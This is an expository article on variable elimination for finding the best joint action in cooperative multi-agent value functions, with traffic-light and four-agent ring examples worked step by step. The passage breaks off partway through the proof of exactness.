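# Variable elimination for choosing the best joint action in factored value functions

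## The problem of choosing one action for each of many agents

Variable elimination is an exact algorithm for maximising a function of many variables that is a sum of smaller functions, each depending on only a few of those variables. It removes the variables one at a time instead of trying every combination of their values. In work on cooperating agents, each variable is one agent's action, and the function gives the value of the agents' joint action to the whole team.

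An agent here is any decision maker, such as a robot or a traffic light controller, that repeatedly observes something, picks an action from a finite list and carries it out. A cooperative team is a group of agents that share one objective. In *Planning Under Uncertainty in Complex Structured Environments*, Guestrin (2003) gives the example of a factory whose section managers all try to maximise the profit of the whole plant, and notes that this is an approximation because real managers also care about their own salaries.

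A joint action assigns one action to each agent. If agent $i$ has $|A_i|$ actions to choose from, the team has $|A_1| \times |A_2| \times \dots \times |A_n|$ joint actions, a number that grows exponentially with the number of agents. Thirty agents with two actions each have $2^{30}$ joint actions, about 1.07 billion. For twenty agents with five actions each, Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives the count as about $9.5 \times 10^{13}$. A computer that checked a million of these every second would need about three years to make a single decision. The problem is old, but *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) still presents it as a central challenge for teams that learn.

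### States, values and the greedy choice

The usual model of a team that acts over time is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has four parts: a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For a team, $a$ is the joint action and $R$ is the reward for the whole team. A discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, makes later rewards count less.

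The action-value function $Q(s,a)$ is the expected long-run reward of taking joint action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. It satisfies

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

A team that knows $Q$ does not have to look ahead any further. In each state it makes the greedy choice, $\arg\max_a Q(s,a)$, which is the joint action with the highest value. This is optimal if $Q$ is correct.

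The team must make the greedy choice at every step, and methods for computing $Q$ must make it too, because the equation above contains a maximum over joint actions. Value iteration, a standard planning method, starts from a guess and repeatedly recomputes that maximum for every state. Policy iteration alternates between evaluating the team's current way of behaving and replacing it with the greedy one. Q-learning, which works from experience without a model, moves its estimate after each observed step towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, where $r$ is the reward just received, so each learning step requires a maximisation. The mathematician Richard Bellman coined the phrase "curse of dimensionality" for the exponential growth in the number of states as the number of variables describing them increases. Guestrin calls the exponential growth in the number of joint actions another such curse.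 A method that can handle huge state spaces can still fail if it lists every joint action explicitly.

### Values that split into small pieces

If $Q$ is an arbitrary table, finding the best joint action requires checking all of the billion entries, because any of them might be the largest. Many practical problems are easier because most agents interact little with most others. Kok and Vlassis (2006), in *Collaborative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning by Payoff Propagation*, observe that in many real domains only agents that are spatially close have to coordinate. *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists sensor networks, wind farms and mobile networks as settings where a sum of local functions can approximate the team's value.

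Each term of such a sum is a local payoff function, and the set of agents whose actions it depends on is its scope. A factored value function is a value function in the form

$$Q(a) = \sum_e Q_e(a_e),$$

where $e$ runs over the scopes and $a_e$ is the part of the joint action that belongs to the agents in scope $e$. The state has dropped out of the notation because the team knows it when it chooses. The local functions normally depend on the state as well, and the agents fill in its current value before they start maximising. Guestrin, Koller and Parr, in *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs*, point out a practical benefit: an agent needs to observe only the state variables that appear in its own local function, and can ignore the rest of the system.

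If Garrido-Merchán's twenty agents form a chain, where each interacts only with the agents directly before and after it, there are 19 neighbouring pairs. Each pair needs a table of $5 \times 5 = 25$ numbers, so only 475 numbers are needed to describe the value of all $9.5 \times 10^{13}$ joint actions. Variable elimination then finds the joint action with the highest value, which the tables don't show directly.

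### Four traffic lights

In *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Urban Traffic Control Using Coordination Graphs*, for example, each agent controls one traffic light and coordinates explicitly with neighbouring lights. Earlier learning controllers each chose the action that was best locally.

Take the four lights at the corners of one city block. Light 1 stands at the north-west corner, light 2 at the north-east, light 3 at the south-west and light 4 at the south-east. Each has two actions: green for north–south traffic (N) or green for east–west traffic (E). When two lights on the same road are both green along that road, a group of cars gets through both without stopping. Suppose the benefits are these, and that every other combination is worth nothing:

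| Local payoff function | Road | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $Q_{12}(a_1,a_2)$ | northern street | 4 if both lights choose E |
| $Q_{34}(a_3,a_4)$ | southern street | 4 if both lights choose E |
| $Q_{13}(a_1,a_3)$ | western avenue | 3 if both lights choose N |
| $Q_{24}(a_2,a_4)$ | eastern avenue | 6 if both lights choose N |

The coordination graph of a factored value function has a node for each agent and an edge between any two agents that share a local payoff function. Here the graph is a square, with edges 1–2, 2–4, 4–3 and 3–1. It has no edge between lights 1 and 4 or between lights 2 and 3, because no road joins those corners directly. Lights without a shared edge can still affect each other indirectly. For example, light 4's action matters to light 2, whose action matters to light 1. If a local payoff function involved three agents, the graph would have an edge between each pair of them.

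The graph depends on how the value function is written as a sum, and the same function can be written in several ways. Adding a table of zeros for lights 1 and 4, for example, would add an edge without changing any value. It is therefore worth looking for a sum with few, small scopes. Sometimes the designer fixes the graph in advance from knowledge of the problem, as Kok and Vlassis do for their learning agents. Guestrin and colleagues instead derive it from a model of how the system behaves and the form they choose for the value function.

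### When agents can choose separately

If no scope contains two agents, each agent can choose its best action independently. The value is then $Q_1(a_1) + Q_2(a_2) + \dots + Q_n(a_n)$, and changing one agent's action affects only that agent's term, so the maximum of the sum equals the sum of the maxima. For thirty agents with two actions each, this means examining 60 values in total. Some learning methods impose this form to make the maximization easy. One is VDN (value decomposition networks), which Amaya-Corredor and colleagues describe as representing the team's Q-function as a sum of per-agent utilities.

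The argument fails when scopes are shared, because the best action for one agent then depends on what another agent does. Suppose each traffic light chooses the action with the largest number in its own two tables. Lights 1 and 3 each have a 4 for E and a 3 for N, so they choose E. Lights 2 and 4 each have a 4 for E and a 6 for N, so they choose N. Only the eastern avenue flows, and the total is 6. If all four lights had chosen N, the total would have been $3 + 6 = 9$, which is the best of the sixteen joint actions.

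Letting the lights adjust one at a time can also fail. If all four start on E, the total is 8. Any light that switches to N by itself loses the value of one street and gains nothing, since the other light on its avenue is still on E, so the total drops to 4. In this example, switching any two or three lights also lowers the total. The team reaches 9 only if all four switch together. Listing the sixteen joint actions is enough to find this, but a few hundred lights have far too many joint actions to list, so a method has to find the best one from the small tables alone.

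### How much a sum of local terms can express

Variable elimination finds the exact maximum of the sum it is given, but that sum often only approximates the team's long-run value. Interactions that are local within one time step spread further over many steps. A failed machine affects its neighbours, which later affect theirs, so the value of an action may eventually depend on the whole system. Guestrin therefore treats the factored form as an approximation, on the view that many value functions are close to a sum of local terms even when they are not equal to one.

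The split is sometimes exact. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues assume that each agent's next state depends only on its own state and action, and that the agents affect one another only through rewards that are sums of local terms. If each agent also acts on its own state alone, the team's long-run value under a fixed policy is a sum over the same groups of agents as the rewards. These strong assumptions suit robots that share a floor and must avoid collisions better than they suit machines in a production line, where one machine's output is the next one's input.

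Limiting the scopes to pairs is a further restriction. *Action-Graph Policies* (2026) proves that for some cooperative problems, even ones that last a single step, no sum of pairwise terms equals the optimal value function. For example, suppose three agents each have a button, and the team earns 1 if all three press and 0 otherwise. No sum of pairwise terms equals this payoff. We can show this by adding up a function's values over the eight joint actions, with a plus sign when an even number of agents press and a minus sign when an odd number do. The total is zero for any function of only two agents' actions, because the third agent's choice flips the sign without changing the value, so it is also zero for any sum of such functions. For the team's payoff, the total is −1. A single local payoff function with all three agents in its scope can represent the game, but it needs a bigger table,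 since a function of $k$ agents with $m$ actions each has $m^k$ entries.

Garrido-Merchán warns that a value function that a neural network learns end to end does not split into local terms unless the network's design forces it to. Forcing it narrows the range of functions the network can represent, so the designer accepts some error in the value in exchange for a maximisation that a computer can finish.

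### Where the method came from

The algorithm is about thirty years older than its use for teams of agents. Umberto Bertelè and Francesco Brioschi, at the Politecnico di Milano, developed it as nonserial dynamic programming. Ordinary dynamic programming, which Bellman had made popular, breaks a problem into a linear sequence of stages, while the nonserial kind allows variables to be connected in other patterns. Bertelè and Brioschi (1971), in *Parametrization in nonserial dynamic programming*, start from a function to be minimised that is a sum of components, each stored as a table over a few variables. They draw an interaction graph that joins two variables whenever some component contains both. If the variables are agents and the sum is maximised instead, this is the coordination graph. One of their examples has five variables in a ring, each with $\sigma$ possible values. Exhaustive search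 needs $5\sigma^5$ table look-ups, while the number needed for elimination grows only with $\sigma^3$. With ten values per variable, exhaustive search needs 500,000 look-ups and elimination needs about 6,000. Their book *Nonserial dynamic programming* (Bertelè and Brioschi, 1972) presents the elimination of variables one by one as the first of three classes of procedure.

In the 1990s the computer scientist Rina Dechter showed that the same idea applies to many kinds of problems. She called it bucket elimination because the algorithm sorts the functions into one "bucket" per variable and processes the buckets in order. *Bucket elimination* (1999) uses this scheme to describe Gaussian elimination for linear equations, tests of whether a logical formula can be true, combinatorial optimisation, and several kinds of reasoning with probabilities.

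In 2001, Guestrin and colleagues introduced the coordination graph and proposed elimination as a way for agents to agree on a joint action. Their example has four agents and four pairwise functions, and its graph is the same square as in the traffic-light example. They called the algorithm virtually identical to variable elimination in a Bayesian network, which is a graphical model (a compact description of a probability distribution over many variables). To the best of their knowledge, only its application to the decisions of multiple collaborating agents was new.

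A graphical model gives the probability of each configuration of its variables as a product of small tables. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of local terms without changing which configuration is most probable. Finding the best joint action is therefore the same computation as finding the most probable configuration of a graphical model. Kok and Vlassis call this correspondence a "direct duality" and use it to transfer algorithms from one field to the other.

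## Writing action selection as a constraint optimisation problem

A constraint optimisation problem asks for values of a set of variables that make a sum of functions, each of a few variables, as large as possible. Choosing a joint action for a factored value function already has this form:

| Team of agents | Constraint optimisation problem |
|---|---|
| agent | variable |
| action | value the variable can take |
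| local payoff function | soft constraint (a preference among combinations) |
| forbidden combination of actions | hard constraint, with payoff $-\infty$ |
| best joint action | optimal assignment |

The traffic light example has four variables, one per light, with two values each, and four soft constraints, one per road. Kok and Vlassis relate choosing a joint action to distributed constraint problems, where each constraint has a cost and the aim is to minimise the total. Reversing the sign of every payoff turns maximising total payoff into minimising total cost.

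### Ruling combinations out

Suppose the city closes a bridge south of the block and forbids lights 2 and 4 from showing N at the same time. To enforce the rule, the designer replaces the 6 in the eastern avenue's table with $-\infty$. Any joint action with that pair then totals $-\infty$, whatever its other terms are. The best remaining choice is E for all four lights, with a total of 8. If every joint action broke some rule, the maximum would be $-\infty$ and the problem would have no valid solution.

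A finite penalty also works if it is larger than the difference between the highest and lowest possible values of the rest of the sum. The four tables always add up to between 0 and 17, so a penalty of 18 is enough here.

Hard constraints have scopes, just as payoffs do. A rule that lights 1 and 4 must not both show E requires a new table with three zeros and one $-\infty$, which adds the edge 1–4 to the coordination graph. The graph becomes denser even though the best joint action of the original problem, N everywhere, already obeys the rule. *Action-Graph Policies* lists some rules that teams typically face, such as "no two robots may select the same resource" and "exactly $K$ agents must be active". The resource rule splits into one small table for each pair of robots, so the graph has every possible edge. The rule about $K$ agents involves every agent's action, so its scope is the whole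 team if the designer writes it as a single term.

A value of $-\infty$ is too strict for constraints that limit a long-run average. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues instead penalise violations with an adjustable weight $\lambda$. For each pair of agents they learn one function, $Q_{\text{prim}}$, for the task and another, $Q_{\text{cost}}$, for collisions, and the team maximises the sum of $Q_{\text{prim}} + \lambda Q_{\text{cost}}$ over all pairs. Changing $\lambda$ does not change the scopes. In their example, one action scores 10 on the task and −5 on the constraint, and another scores 9 and −1, so the second, safer action has the higher total once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.25. They tested this on a simulated task in which three agents had to spread out over three landmarks without colliding. Moderate values of $\lambda$ gave 70–82% coverage of the landmarks at 93–99% safety. Values of 5 or more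 did not rule out collisions, because the agents moved erratically to avoid predicted collisions and this could cause new ones.

### Filling in the state

The agents fill in the current state before they maximise. They cannot choose the state, so only the actions become variables.

Suppose the eastern avenue's payoff is the number of cars waiting there, provided that lights 2 and 4 both show N. With six cars waiting, the table is the one from the first section, and N everywhere is best with a total of 9. With one car waiting, N everywhere is worth only 4, and E everywhere wins with 8. The team therefore solves a new problem at each step, usually with the same graph and different numbers. (With no cars waiting the table is all zeros and the edge 2–4 could go. Some methods exploit terms that apply only in some contexts.)

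Guestrin and colleagues assume that the agents can observe the relevant state variables. Amato and Oliehoek (2014), in *Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs*, study teams that cannot see the whole state but share all their observations, without noise, cost or delay. Such a team has one joint history of actions and observations, which it plugs into the value function in place of the state.

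### Deriving the local terms from a model

A designer who has a model of how the system behaves can compute the local terms from it. Guestrin and colleagues describe the state by variables $X_1, \dots, X_n$ and write $X_i'$ for the value of $X_i$ at the next step. Each $X_i'$ has a short list of parents, which are the current state variables and actions that directly influence it. The transition probability is then a product:

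$$P(x' \mid s, a) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i' \mid \text{parents of } X_i').$$

They approximate the long-run value of the next state by a sum of functions $h_j$, each of a few state variables. (How to compute the weights of this sum is a matter for planning.) The one-step lookahead value of a joint action is its immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. The expectation of $h_j$ is

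$$g_j(s,a) = \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid s,a)\, h_j(x'),$$

which Guestrin and colleagues call the backprojection of $h_j$. As written, it is a sum over every possible next state, and there are exponentially many. Most of that sum disappears, though. In their four-agent example, $h_1$ depends only on $X_1'$, whose parents are $X_1$ and the actions of agents 1 and 2. Splitting off the factor for $X_1'$ gives

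$$g_1 = \sum_{x_1'} P(x_1' \mid x_1, a_1, a_2)\, h_1(x_1') \times \sum_{x_2',\dots,x_n'} \prod_{i=2}^{n} P(x_i' \mid \text{parents of } X_i').$$

The second sum adds up the probabilities of everything that could happen to the other variables, so it equals 1. What remains depends on $x_1$, $a_1$ and $a_2$ only. The same steps work for any $h_j$: the backprojection depends only on the parents of the variables in $h_j$. If the reward is also a sum of local terms $r_j$, the local payoff functions are

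$$Q_j = r_j + \gamma\, g_j.$$

For example, suppose that a long queue on the northern street at the next step is worth −10 and a short one 0, and that $\gamma = 0.9$. If the queue is long now, it stays long with probability 0.2 when lights 1 and 2 both show E, and with probability 0.7 otherwise. The backprojection is then −2 when both show E and −7 otherwise. With an immediate reward of 4 when both lights show E, the table has $4 - 1.8 = 2.2$ for that combination and $-6.3$ for the other three. Coordinating on E therefore gains 8.5, more than twice the immediate reward. If the queue is short now and grows long with probability 0.1 whatever the lights do, the gain is just 4.

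Backprojection can enlarge a function's scope. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011) gives an example in which the parents of $X_i'$ are $X_{i-1}$ and $X_i$, so a function of one variable becomes a function of two. A second backprojection would add $X_{i-2}$, and after $k$ backprojections the scope would contain $k+1$ variables. Looking ahead one step and using an approximate value function after that stops this growth. The backprojection is exact, so all the error comes from the approximate value function.

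### Choosing the terms without a model

A team that learns from experience has no list of parents to consult, so the designer usually decides in advance which agents share a term. In a computer network with one agent per machine, for example, the obvious graph is the network itself. Amato and Oliehoek assume that the designer can easily find a suitable split. In their firefighting problem, ten agents with three actions each fight fires in a row of houses, and each of nine terms covers the two agents on either side of a house. These terms need 81 numbers instead of 59,049. The saving is smaller in their grid of eight sensors, where four terms with five agents each need 972 numbers instead of 6,561.

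Kok and Vlassis compare two ways of laying out the terms. An agent-based decomposition has one term per agent, which depends on that agent's action and the actions of all its neighbours. An edge-based decomposition has one term per pair of neighbours. Their example has four agents in a line, in the order 2–1–3–4:

| | Terms | Entries with 5 actions per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-based | $Q_1(a_1,a_2,a_3)$, $Q_2(a_1,a_2)$, $Q_3(a_1,a_3,a_4)$, $Q_4(a_3,a_4)$ | 300 |
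| Edge-based | $Q_{12}(a_1,a_2)$, $Q_{13}(a_1,a_3)$, $Q_{34}(a_3,a_4)$ | 75 |

The gap widens quickly as agents gain neighbours. An agent with six neighbours needs one table of $5^7 = 78{,}125$ entries in the agent-based form, but six tables totalling 150 entries in the edge-based form. The agent-based form can express effects that depend on three or more agents at once, but it also makes the coordination graph denser. In the example, agents 2 and 3 now share a term, as do agents 1 and 4, so the graph is no longer a line.

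Preferences that concern a single agent do not need their own tables. *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* points out that every agent in a connected graph belongs to some edge, so the designer can add the agent's own term to that edge's table.

Pairwise terms can express much more than single-agent terms. *PairVDN* (2025) gives the example of a team that does best when all its agents choose the same action. A sum of pairwise terms can represent this by rewarding each pair that matches, but a sum of single-agent terms cannot, even for two agents with actions 0 and 1. In any sum of single-agent terms, the values of (0,0) and (1,1) add up to the same total as the values of (0,1) and (1,0), so the matching combinations cannot both have higher values than the other two.

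### Terms over three or more agents

Kok and Vlassis restrict their method to pairwise terms and describe a standard way to convert larger terms, which is to add an artificial agent for each one. For example, the three agents with buttons from the first section earn 1 if all three press. The artificial agent has eight actions, one for each combination of the three real agents' actions. Its payoff is 1 for the combination in which all three press and 0 for the others. A pairwise table links it to each real agent, with 0 where the real agent's action agrees with the combination and $-\infty$ where it does not. At the maximum, the artificial agent's action must therefore match the combination that the real agents play. Every term now involves at most two agents, counting the artificial one.

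This conversion increases the number of table entries from 8 to $8 + 3 \times 16 = 56$. In general, the artificial agent for a term over $k$ agents with $m$ actions each has $m^k$ actions, which is almost ten million for ten agents with five actions each. Maximising over the artificial agent's action gives back the original table. The conversion is useful for algorithms that accept only pairwise terms, but variable elimination handles larger terms directly.

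### When a sum can match the true values

All of this assumes that a sum of small terms describes the problem well. For some problems the sum is exact. Garrido-Merchán points to polymatrix games, in which each agent's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from two-player games with its neighbours, so the team's total is a sum of pairwise terms by definition. For teams that act over time, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues prove that the optimal action-value function splits exactly if the agents move independently, the rewards are local and no agent belongs to more than one group. If groups overlap, the split may be inexact, because an agent in two groups has to compromise between them. *Multi-agent Markov Entanglement* (2025) gives a weaker condition for an exact split when two agents follow a fixed policy and the team's reward is a sum of one term per agent. The agents can depend on each other, as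 long as their joint transition probabilities are a weighted combination of those of independent systems.

Parity is an example at the other extreme. Three agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team earns 1 if the number of 1s is even and 0 if it is odd. In the alternating sum used for the three buttons, the four even combinations (000, 011, 101 and 110) each contribute $+1$ and the odd ones contribute nothing:

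$$\sum_{a} (-1)^{a_1+a_2+a_3}\, F(a) = 4.$$

For any sum of pairwise terms $\hat F$, the signed sum is 0, as before, so the errors $F(a) - \hat F(a)$, taken with the same signs, add up to 4. At least one of the eight errors must therefore be 0.5 or more in size. No pairwise sum has a smaller maximum error than the constant function 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 everywhere and gives no information about which joint action to choose.

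*Action-Graph Policies* uses parity to prove its theorem that pairwise terms are not always sufficient. With more than three agents, the proof fixes the extra agents' actions at 0, leaving three to consider. The printed calculation has a sign slip that gives −2 instead of 4, but the proof only requires a nonzero value. Larger terms also fail unless one includes the whole team. For parity among $n$ agents, the alternating sum is $2^{n-1}$, and any term that omits an agent contributes 0 to it. Dividing by the $2^n$ joint actions again gives an error of at least 0.5. *Action-Graph Policies* also notes that larger terms mean more tables as well as bigger ones, because the number of possible $k$-agent terms grows as $N^k$ for $N$ agents.

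### What an inaccurate sum can cost

Let $Q$ be the true value function in the current state, and suppose that the factored function $\hat Q$ is within $\varepsilon$ of it for every joint action. Let $a^*$ be the truly best joint action and $\hat a$ the one that maximises $\hat Q$. Then

$$Q(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat Q(\hat a) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; \hat Q(a^*) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; Q(a^*) - 2\varepsilon.$$

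The outer steps use the error bound, and the middle step uses the fact that $\hat a$ maximises $\hat Q$. The team therefore loses at most $2\varepsilon$ by choosing the joint action that maximises the sum. If an approximate algorithm returns a joint action whose $\hat Q$-value is $\delta$ below the maximum, the middle step adds $\delta$ to the bound, making it $2\varepsilon + \delta$. Variable elimination makes $\delta$ zero but does not change $\varepsilon$, so an exact maximiser may be hardly better than a rough one when $\varepsilon$ is large.

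By the same inequalities, if $\hat a$ has a value more than $2\varepsilon$ higher than every other joint action under $\hat Q$, it is also the best joint action under $Q$.

A team that acts repeatedly can lose up to $2\varepsilon$ at each step. With discounting, these losses add up to at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, the bound that Amaya-Corredor and colleagues use. At $\gamma = 0.95$ this bound is $40\varepsilon$, so small errors in the values can matter a good deal.

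In the parity example the bound is uninformative, because the smallest possible $\varepsilon$ for a pairwise sum is 0.5, which only guarantees a loss of at most 1, and no joint action can lose more than that. The constant function shows that the bound can be tight. Every joint action ties for its maximum, so a team that breaks the tie badly earns 0 when it could have earned 1.

The harder problem in practice is that $\varepsilon$ is unknown. If the terms come from one-step lookahead with a correct model, $\varepsilon$ is at most $\gamma$ times the largest error in the approximate value function, but that error is also unknown. Amato and Oliehoek observe that fitting a sum of local terms is a special case of linear regression, and that there is no good way to bound the quality of such a fit in advance. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues divide the error into parts due to the split itself, approximate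 maximisation, limited data and the neural network. They argue that the part due to the split is small in their navigation task because collision penalties are weak compared with the rewards for reaching landmarks, but this argument does not give a value for $\varepsilon$.

Amato and Oliehoek also prove a guarantee that does not require an accurate fit. In their method, each local table records the average total payoff the team received when the agents in that scope took a given combination of actions, and the team maximises the sum of these tables. The sum counts some payoffs more than once where scopes overlap. The chosen joint action is still close to optimal if the actions of the shared agents make little difference to the overlapping terms and the team samples its actions suitably.

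### Accurate values and good choices

The $2\varepsilon$ bound describes the worst case, and a sum with large errors can still have its maximum at an optimal joint action. For parity, the number of agents that choose 0 is a sum of single-agent terms that approximates the payoff poorly, but its maximum is at 000, which is optimal. Every one-step problem has a sum of single-agent terms with an optimal maximum, because the terms can reward each agent for playing its part of some optimal joint action. However, the designer has to know that joint action to write the sum down. For parity, a least-squares fit with equal weight on all eight joint actions gives the constant 0.5, which doesn't distinguish between them.

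Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues (2019), in *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well learned sums identify the best joint actions. They trained small neural networks on one-step games with six agents, using 100,000 random joint actions per game, and compared sums of single-agent terms with sums over various sets of pairs and triples of agents. In one game, the agents had to split evenly between two actions. The single-agent terms identified only about 5 of the 20 best joint actions, while a sum over all 15 pairs identified all of them. The sum over all pairs also identified every best joint action in two games with local payoffs, one about fighting fires and the other about avoiding radio interference.

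The clearest failure was a game called the Platonia Dilemma, in which the team earns 6 if exactly one agent sends a telegram and 0 otherwise. Every factorisation they tried preferred the joint action in which nobody sends one, and so lost the whole reward. The least-squares fit explains why. If $k$ agents send, the pairwise sum with the smallest average squared error over the 64 joint actions has the value

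$$\tfrac{3}{8}(3-k)(5-k).$$

The best-fitting pairwise sum is 5.625 when nobody sends and only 3 when exactly one agent does. Its mean squared error is 1.69, the same as Castellini and colleagues report for their networks with all pairs, so training those networks for longer would not have helped. Using triples did not help either, as the error was the same. However, a pairwise sum that gives 1 for each agent that sends and −2 for each pair that both send has the right maximum. An exact maximiser would solve the game with that sum, but with the best-fitting sum it reliably picks a joint action worth nothing.

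A closer fit can lead to a worse choice. In the Climb Game, the team earns 6 if all six agents choose a particular action, 0 if only some of them do, and 3 if none do. A sum over triples of agents fitted these payoffs better than a sum over pairs, with a mean squared error of 0.17 against 0.25. But maximising the sum over pairs gave the best joint action, while maximising the sum over triples gave one worth 3. Only one of the 729 joint actions is the best, so a large error in its value barely affects the mean squared error.

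These games are designed to be difficult for factored functions, and they are small enough to list every joint action, which is not possible for larger teams. In Amato and Oliehoek's firefighting problem with four agents, a search over whole joint actions eventually overtook the factored methods, one of which levelled off because of its approximation error. With ten agents, the same search was only slightly better than random choice, and the factored methods did much better than the search.

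## Running the elimination step by step

To remove an agent, variable elimination replaces all the functions that involve it with a single new function, which gives the best value the agent can add for each combination of its neighbours' actions. When no agents are left, the remaining value is the maximum. A second pass through the agents in reverse order then gives each agent its action.

In the formulation of Guestrin and colleagues, the algorithm maintains a set $\mathcal{F}$ of functions. At the start, $\mathcal{F}$ contains the local payoff functions for the current state. The first pass repeats these steps until no agent remains:

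1. Pick an agent $i$ that is still in the problem.
2. Take every function whose scope contains $i$ out of $\mathcal{F}$.
3. Add these functions together. The sum depends on $a_i$ and on $a_{N(i)}$, the actions of the agents that share a function with $i$ at this point. These agents are its current neighbours.
4. For each combination of the neighbours' actions, find the action of agent $i$ that makes the sum largest. Record the largest value in the conditional payoff function $e_i(a_{N(i)})$ and the action in the best-response function $B_i(a_{N(i)})$.
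5. Put $e_i$ into $\mathcal{F}$ and store $B_i$ for later.

The second pass has one step:

6. Go through the agents in reverse order. Each agent looks up its action in $B_i$, using the actions its neighbours have already chosen.

When the second pass reaches an agent, its neighbours from step 3 have already chosen their actions, because they were eliminated after it and the second pass runs in reverse order. The last agent eliminated has no neighbours, so its conditional payoff function is a single number, the maximum, and its best response is a single action.

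### Four agents in a ring

Guestrin and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with the function

$$Q = Q_1(a_1,a_2) + Q_2(a_2,a_4) + Q_3(a_1,a_3) + Q_4(a_3,a_4).$$

They give no numbers, so suppose that each agent has two actions, 0 and 1, with the following payoffs. The column headings list the two actions in the same order as the function's arguments, so $Q_2$ is 5 when $a_2 = 0$ and $a_4 = 1$.

| | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
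|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Q_1(a_1,a_2)$ | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| $Q_2(a_2,a_4)$ | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| $Q_3(a_1,a_3)$ | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| $Q_4(a_3,a_4)$ | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Start with agent 4. Its action does not affect $Q_1$ or $Q_3$, so the maximisation over $a_4$ needs only the other two functions:

$$\max_{a_1,a_2,a_3} \Big\{ Q_1(a_1,a_2) + Q_3(a_1,a_3) + \max_{a_4} \big[ Q_2(a_2,a_4) + Q_4(a_3,a_4) \big] \Big\}.$$

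The inner maximum depends on what agents 2 and 3 do, so agent 4 works it out for all four cases:

| $a_2$ | $a_3$ | sum if $a_4=0$ | sum if $a_4=1$ | $e_4(a_2,a_3)$ | $B_4(a_2,a_3)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 5 + 0 = 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 5 + 2 = 7 | 7 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 3 | 0 |

The function $e_4$ replaces $Q_2$ and $Q_4$. Agents 2 and 3 shared no function before, but $e_4$ depends on both their actions, so the coordination graph gains the edge 2–3. The remaining problem has three agents and the functions $Q_1$, $Q_3$ and $e_4$.

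Agent 3 goes next. It appears in $Q_3$ and $e_4$, and its neighbours are now agents 1 and 2. (In the formula for this step, Guestrin and colleagues misprint $e_4$ as $e_1$.)

| $a_1$ | $a_2$ | sum if $a_3=0$ | sum if $a_3=1$ | $e_3(a_1,a_2)$ | $B_3(a_1,a_2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 + 5 = 5 | 2 + 7 = 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 + 6 = 6 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 + 5 = 7 | 1 + 7 = 8 | 8 | 1 |
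| 1 | 1 | 2 + 6 = 8 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 8 | 0 |

Only $Q_1$ and $e_3$ are left, and both depend on agents 1 and 2. If agent 1 plays 0, their sum is $4 + 9 = 13$ when agent 2 plays 0 and $0 + 6 = 6$ when agent 2 plays 1. If agent 1 plays 1, the sums are $1 + 8 = 9$ and $3 + 8 = 11$. So $e_2(0) = 13$ with $B_2(0) = 0$, and $e_2(1) = 11$ with $B_2(1) = 1$.

Agent 1 compares 13 with 11 and chooses action 0. The second pass then runs backwards through the stored best responses. Agent 2 plays $B_2(0) = 0$, agent 3 plays $B_3(0,0) = 1$, and agent 4 plays $B_4(0,1) = 1$. The best joint action is therefore $(0,0,1,1)$. The original functions sum to $4 + 5 + 2 + 2 = 13$ at this joint action, which matches the maximum found by elimination.

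The table $e_2$ also shows that if agent 1's action is fixed at 1 in advance, the team's best total is 11, which it gets from $(1,1,0,0)$. As with the traffic lights, a team that improves its joint action one agent at a time can get stuck there, because the total falls to 6 if agent 1 switches, to 7 if agent 2 or agent 3 does, and to 5 if agent 4 does. Elimination avoids this problem because it doesn't work by improving a current joint action.

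### Counting the work

Removing agent 4 takes eight sums, two for each of the four combinations of its neighbours' actions. Removing agent 3 takes another eight, and agent 2 takes four. The last step compares two values for agent 1, for a total of 22 candidates. Listing all 16 joint actions would have meant fewer candidates, but each would have required adding four numbers instead of two.

The advantage of elimination grows with the number of agents. In a ring of $n$ agents with two actions each, every agent except the last two has two neighbours when it is eliminated, so the total is $8(n-2) + 4 + 2 = 8n - 10$. For five agents this is 30, compared with 32 joint actions. For thirty agents it is 230, compared with 1,073,741,824 joint actions.

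With $m$ actions per agent, the count for a ring of $n$ agents is $(n-2)m^3 + m^2 + m$. It grows with the cube of $m$, as Bertelè and Brioschi found for their ring of five variables. A chain takes less computation because an agent at its end has only one neighbour. For Garrido-Merchán's chain of twenty agents, the first pass takes 475 operations, one for each table entry.

### Why the result is exact

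The proof rests on a simple identity:

$$a + \max(b,c) = \max(a+b,\; a+c).$$

Adding the same number to two options does not change which is larger. The identity extends to any number of options and still holds if some values are $-\infty$, so hard constraints need no special treatment.

Suppose the algorithm is about to remove agent $i$. Divide the functions in $\mathcal{F}$ into those that do not involve $a_i$, with sum $R(a_{-i})$, and those that do, with sum $S(a_i, a_{N(i)})$. Here $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of all the other remaining agents. For any fixed $a_{-i}$, the value of $R$ is a constant, so by the identity

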